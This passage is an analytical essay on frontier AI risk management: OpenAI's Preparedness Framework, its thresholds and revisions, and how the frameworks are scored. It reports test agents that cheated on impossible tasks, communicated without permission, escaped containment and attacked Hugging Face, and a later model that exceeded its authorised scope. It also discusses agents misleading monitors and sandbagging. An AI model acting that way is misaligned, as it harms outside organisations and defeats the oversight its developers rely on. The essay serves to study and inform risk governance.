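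The label also affected OpenAI's response before the breach. Agents in an earlier round of the same test had caused an outage in early July. OpenAI's responders found a security compromise, repaired the weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were again communicating without permission. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the earlier messages between agents. A more thorough repair might have prevented the breach, but also treating the agents' behaviour as a problem would have given OpenAI a reason to change the tasks or keep the research model out of the test.

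Like false citations, the breach is easier to manage as one entry, "agents attack an outside organisation", with an owner for each cause: the impossible tasks, the agents' tendency to cheat, their influence on each other, their skill and the weak containment. If each cause had its own entry, the security team could close its entry while the others stayed open. Influence between agents is the cause most likely to be left out, since few documents in the MIT repository cover multi-agent risks.

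### Harm before release

The attack happened during testing, which many registers leave out because they cover systems only from purchase or release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the second model as a pre-release one. OpenAI's later report calls it a research prototype that was never intended for release, so a process that assesses models shortly before launch might never have examined it.

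Tests can also be more dangerous than ordinary use. To find out what a model can do, developers remove safeguards, set hard tasks and let it work for a long time. In OpenAI's data, agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the unauthorised discussions. A test meant to measure one risk can create another, so developers need to assess the risks of the test itself.

OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it checked. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses for customers cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. These results are reassuring for customers, but they describe the residual risk of a different system from the one that caused the harm.

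The number of agents also matters, because a low attack rate per agent can still produce many attacks. Suppose 5% of agents would attack an outside system in a test, and 0.05% would do so in ordinary use. A test with 20,000 agents and a product with two million would each produce 1,000 attackers. The true rate in ordinary use could be even lower, because ordinary tasks are less likely to be impossible.

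Hugging Face had neither trained nor deployed the models. It could list "attack by AI agents" among its risks, but it could not have known that this test was under way. Only OpenAI could have assessed the risk in advance, and most of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

### What one incident says about likelihood

A committee scoring the likelihood of such a breach has only one event as evidence. If these events occur independently at a steady rate, one event in a year is compatible with an average rate anywhere from about one every 40 years to five or six a year (95% confidence interval). That range would cover several rows of most risk matrices.

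Counting agents instead of breaches overstates the amount of evidence. About 700 agents took part, but they shared discoveries and followed one another, so they were not 700 independent cases. The participation rate also depends on which agents are counted. At most about 3.5% of all the agents joined the attack (700 of at least 20,000), compared with over 90% of the 533 that had been in contact with other agents for at least four hours before it began.

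Less serious incidents also provide evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and OpenAI's own account includes unauthorised messages and internet access in May. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such logs could show how often agents break their limits, but whether this would lead to serious outside harm would still be uncertain. Like other incident records, the logs would also depend on how hard people looked for incidents.

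OpenAI attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may be rare across OpenAI's work, but it was much less surprising in this test. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited as intended. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages since May.

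The breach therefore supports a conditional estimate better than a general one. A developer could record such an attack as likely when persistent agents can reach one another and work for days on tasks that may be impossible, and leave other conditions blank until it has evidence. This would also show which changes should lower the estimate. For example, removing the 198 unsolved tasks would help, but the developer could then no longer use them to test whether a stronger model could solve any of them.

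## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the choice of which risks to track

A frontier developer could test each new model for hundreds of dangers, but only a few can delay a release. OpenAI chooses these few risks in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for dealing with catastrophic risks that it introduced as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the company began releasing a GPT-4o update that gave users flattering responses.

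Unlike the hospital's register, the framework has no scores or ranking. OpenAI checks each risk against five criteria. If a risk fails any of them, OpenAI leaves it out of the group it watches most closely, however likely the risk is.

### The five criteria

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability becomes a "tracked category" if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria.

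| Criterion | Meaning | Example: help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | The model guides a novice through making a known pathogen |
| Measurable | Tests of the capability closely track the potential for harm | Experts write questions about laboratory problems |
| Severe | The harm could reach the level defined above | An outbreak kills thousands |
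| Net new | The same people could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | A search engine would not have been enough for the novice |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun | Nobody can recall a pathogen |

The framework has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Another five, called "research categories", could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI studies these and tries to develop tests for them.

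The "measurable" criterion is largely separate from severity. Nuclear weapons would clearly count as severe, but OpenAI put them among the research categories. It explains that it cannot fully study the risk alone because the key information is classified, and that anyone building a bomb would also need material that is very hard to get. The criterion still has a practical purpose, since a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger a safeguard. But as NIST warns, a risk that nobody can measure may still be high.

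### From a test result to a decision

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
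| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

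OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards for a High model before releasing it, and for a Critical model while still developing it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model in any of the three categories until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the text does not contain such a standard.

OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the tests have to be quick to repeat because models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or orders deeper tests, such as laboratory studies.

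If the model has crossed the capability threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the residual risk. The committee then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. These leaders are also responsible for the company's commercial success, so the process depends heavily on how they respond to an inconvenient recommendation.

The framework covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 probably did not qualify, and it could have passed every test in the framework, because it changed how readily the model agreed with people rather than what it could do.

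### Where the five named risks end up

None of the five risks that recur in these cases is a tracked category. The table applies OpenAI's definitions to each risk, but the verdicts are interpretations, not OpenAI's own.

| Risk | Where it most clearly fails | Where OpenAI handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Net new: people and simpler software discriminated long before 2021 | General safety work |
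| Privacy loss | Severe: exposure rarely causes deaths or losses on the required scale | General safety work and rules for model behaviour |
| Hallucination | Instantaneous or irremediable: people can often correct a false statement before it does harm | Rules for model behaviour, and checks before release |
| Overreliance | Instantaneous or irremediable: it develops slowly, and people can often reverse it | Rules for model behaviour, and tests for emotional reliance |
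| Goal drift | Measurable: existing simulations cover only simple tasks | Related research categories, and safeguards against misaligned models |

OpenAI's *Safety at every step*, a web page on its general safety work, lists bias and private information as separate topics. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour are in a public document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. These values are relevant to hallucination and overreliance, but OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the new rules. Violating a Model Spec value also has no automatic consequence, unlike crossing a threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

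Privacy loss comes closer to qualifying as a tracked risk than its reputation as an everyday problem suggests. In 2021, nobody could identify the people behind pseudonyms at scale for a few dollars each, and nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. Privacy loss therefore meets at least two of the criteria that bias and hallucination do not clearly meet, and fails mainly on severity.

Whether a risk counts as severe depends on whether OpenAI adds up harms from separate events. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot seriously injures one in 200,000 of its 800 million users in a year. Those 4,000 injuries would meet the definition of severe harm, which does not require the harm to come from a single event. But OpenAI seems to have had disasters in mind, since all three tracked categories involve dangers that could produce one.

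Goal drift is also difficult to classify, because it is a propensity and the tracked categories concern capabilities. OpenAI does include propensity in its definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards, but an agent that loses track of its instructions fits neither definition.

The new Model Spec may not make it easier to distinguish misaligned goals from execution errors. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the old version listed them as separate sources of risk, while the new one combines them as failures that originate with the model. He would have kept them separate, and the hospital's pharmacy agent shows why, since it could have had either problem.

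### The removal of persuasion

The first version of the framework tracked persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI removed this category in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where a video came from, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but it did not specify which one. OpenAI said it would continue to deal with the risk by restricting political campaigning with its products, investigating influence operations and applying the Model Spec.

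Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this reasoning covers only the milder forms of persuasion. Under the framework's first version, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Labels on videos would do little to prevent that. He also argued that such a framework exists to track dangers long before they become problems. When he asked o3, an OpenAI model, to assess the company's argument, it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

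That seems the better choice, because the research categories exist for dangers that do not yet meet the criteria, and OpenAI put five other capabilities in them. OpenAI may still be right that no model was near the old Critical level, and that monitoring accounts works better against propaganda than testing a model does.

OpenAI returned to manipulation a year later for legal reasons. In May 2026, it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation. The framework therefore covers manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

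The two policies also set very different thresholds for harm. The newer one includes risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count there, but would be far too small for the Preparedness Framework. The chatbot that injures 4,000 people one at a time does enough harm for the Preparedness Framework but not for the newer policy, because no single incident comes near 50 deaths. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so a danger can be important enough to include in a legal document and still have no threshold in the company's primary policy.

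The difference is easy to miss. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* still listed harmful persuasion among the Preparedness Framework's high-risk areas, 16 months after OpenAI removed it.

### Long-range autonomy

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that could realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The first version of the framework had a single category called model autonomy. The second version split it into one tracked category, self-improvement, and two research categories, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. OpenAI made these two research categories because it did not yet understand well enough how they would lead to severe harm.

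OpenAI still addresses autonomy. If a model reaches High in any tracked category, the company must also report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also warns that a model with both cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitoring, which could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

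The July breach, in which hundreds of agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, looked much like what that warning described. It weakens the claim that nobody could yet describe the causal path. It does not prove that long-range autonomy met all five criteria, because the damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Critics had found the safeguards weak from the beginning. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the new version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, a subject that had received one sentence in the first version. But it called the new text "totally inadequate" on misalignment, partly because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked. OpenAI could claim effective oversight whether a test caught a misbehaving agent 70% of the time or 99.9% of the time.

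### Classifying a model before anyone is sure

A model's capability can be unclear for weeks. OpenAI's policy is to count the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and methods may reveal more ability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out.

This precaution makes sense when leaving out necessary safeguards would do much more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose safeguards would cost a developer $10 million in delays and lost customers, and leaving them out when they are needed would cause an expected $1 billion of harm. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1% ($10 million ÷ $1 billion). Most precautionary classifications could therefore turn out to be wrong and the policy would still be sensible.

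In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing. It applied the High classification as a precaution later that year. In December, it said it was planning as though new models could pose a high cybersecurity risk. A label that applies to nearly every new model can still trigger safeguards, but it no longer helps identify which of those models is most dangerous.

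OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that tests over the previous few days meant the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and arranged for outside organisations to test it.

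OpenAI had not yet classified Astra and continued its evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with additional safeguards.

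The 25 days between the two announcements tested the precautionary rule. If OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as Critical, the 2025 text would have required it to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. Instead, it paused the work that fell short of the new controls, stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. One could defend this as a proportionate response to preliminary evidence, but it is less strict than the text suggests, and OpenAI set the new standard when it already had a model that needed one.

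OpenAI later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that is right, OpenAI held the model back because of its propensity to exceed that scope, although the framework's thresholds are about capabilities.

### The promised rewrite

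In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 4 December 2026, three months after it classified Astra as Critical.

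OpenAI has instead described its new practices in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI wants such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It was still working on a framework to codify this.

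OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in closed test environments | Sandboxing and monitoring, with no live internet access during frontier training |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Monitoring whenever the model uses tools, with more weight on its alignment |
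| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's alignment, and controls in the system around it |

This improves on a process centred on release, because the July breach happened during testing and involved a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The company now has its strongest models try to escape the closed environments, so that it can find weak points before a model finds them during a training run. The post says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but doesn't make clear when it must.

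Who does this work also matters. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Without a current framework, outsiders have few ways to check what difference any reorganisation made.

### Thresholds based on perplexity

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds that the whole industry could share, based mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show above all that people can still monitor its models.

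A general measure like this could reveal that a model is broadly more capable before anyone has thought of the right specialised test, but it gives little information about which dangerous skills the model has. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that the measure's values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

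The comparison is difficult partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 500 on the same passage. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model's loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If the other company's software splits it into 200 tokens, the loss per token is 2.5 and the perplexity is about 12.2. The two models would fall on opposite sides of a shared perplexity limit of 10, even though they predict the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also need to agree on a test text and keep it out of all their training data.

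### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people would face anyway, depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI fixes the baseline at a particular date for some of its capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, even if a competitor's model already gives the same help. If the baseline moved with each new release, every company could point to the others' models and conclude that its own added no risk.

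For safeguards, however, OpenAI allows the baseline to move. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

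Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 90% and still be more protective than the rival. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests to its model, 100 would then succeed instead of ten. The overall risk might barely rise, because attackers would probably use the rival's model anyway. Fewer biologists would also have harmless questions refused. But if the rival later withdrew its model, OpenAI's would be the easier target, and the framework has no procedure for returning to 99%.

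Several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that this could gradually weaken standards across the industry.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, also takes account of competitors. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's clause affects how strong its safeguards have to be, while Anthropic's change affects whether it pauses development at all. The argument for both is that if a careful company holds back alone, a careless one may take the lead. This is a serious argument, but every company in a close race can use it at the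 same time.

### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A capability threshold sets when a developer should add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own committee and leaders decide what is sufficient. The aviation rule limits the risk itself, to one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, a failure with exactly that probability would happen about once every 20 years.

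Engineers can check this without flying a test aircraft for a billion hours. Suppose an aircraft has three systems, any one of which can keep it safe, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. Engineers can measure each system's failure rate in a reasonable time, but they also have to show that the failures are independent, for example that a single fire or software fault will not disable all three.

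OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that one can prevent harm if another fails. If three layers each stopped 99% of dangerous actions independently, only one in a million would get through. But an agent skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at misleading a monitor, so the layers may not fail independently. If one dangerous action in 1,000 can defeat all three, the share that gets through is at least 1,000 times as large. Unlike an aircraft's backup systems, these layers may also face an opponent that looks for a way to disable them together.

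The "risk tiers" for cyberattacks and weapons in OpenAI's newer policy describe what a model can do, although the term sounds closer to the aviation approach. Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. The policy requires OpenAI to consider the probability and scale of harm when it judges residual risk, but sets no maximum probability.

### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

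Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. They break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method for AI.

Suppose a developer estimates the chance that, in a given year, its model will contribute to a biological attack that kills thousands of people.

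| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A group tries to use the model for an attack | 10% | 2% to 50% |
| It gets past the safeguards, if it tries | 10% | 2% to 50% |
| It makes a working weapon, if it gets the help | 10% | 2% to 50% |
| The attack kills thousands, if the weapon works | 10% | 2% to 50% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives one in 10,000 a year. Each of the four steps could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 25 (5 to the power of √4), which gives a range of one in 250,000 to one in 400. If the developer has underestimated or overestimated every step, perhaps because it misjudged the model's ability throughout, the range is one in 6.25 million to one in 16.

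The main objection to setting a limit on risk is that such error bars are too wide to determine whether a model exceeds it. If the limit were one in 100,000, this model might be 250 times over it or well under it. Broad tiers don't fully solve the problem. If one tier covered risks above one in 10,000 and the next covered risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million, even the narrower range of estimates would include parts of both. A company could also choose the figures that put its model in the tier it wanted.

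These are strong reasons not to approve a release based on a single number, but weaker reasons not to make the calculation. A safeguard that halves the chance of getting past the filters halves the total, whatever the other steps are. The table also shows which assumption deserves more research, and people who disagree can say which one they dispute. A developer that refuses to estimate the probability still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but it doesn't say what that level is.

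A developer could combine the two approaches by using a rough limit on risk to set its capability thresholds, with a margin for uncertainty, and then using the thresholds in its daily work because they are easier to test. OpenAI's safety cases could eventually do something similar. The company calls these safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of AI capability.

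### How outsiders scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, used 65 weighted criteria to compare the published frameworks of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

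| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm. A probabilistic assessment also begins this way. Risk modelling belongs to the area with the lowest median score. Risk analysis and evaluation, where a company should state how much risk it accepts and how its thresholds keep risk within that limit, had the lowest top score. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

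Most companies also scored close to zero for looking for unknown risks, because they concentrate on fixed lists of risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. A developer that chooses its categories in advance can carefully apply its five criteria to every risk it considers and still miss one that nobody thought to consider.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. They record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and involve some subjective judgement. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also the lead author of the standard they used, and a different standard might have produced higher scores. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since, so the 2025 ranking may no longer hold.

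Scientific uncertainty is a weaker excuse for the gap in governance, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer or an internal auditor without predicting what its next model can do. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit.

The law may discourage companies from making more precise commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could much more easily show that a company had broken a promise to keep a risk below one in 100,000 a year than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.
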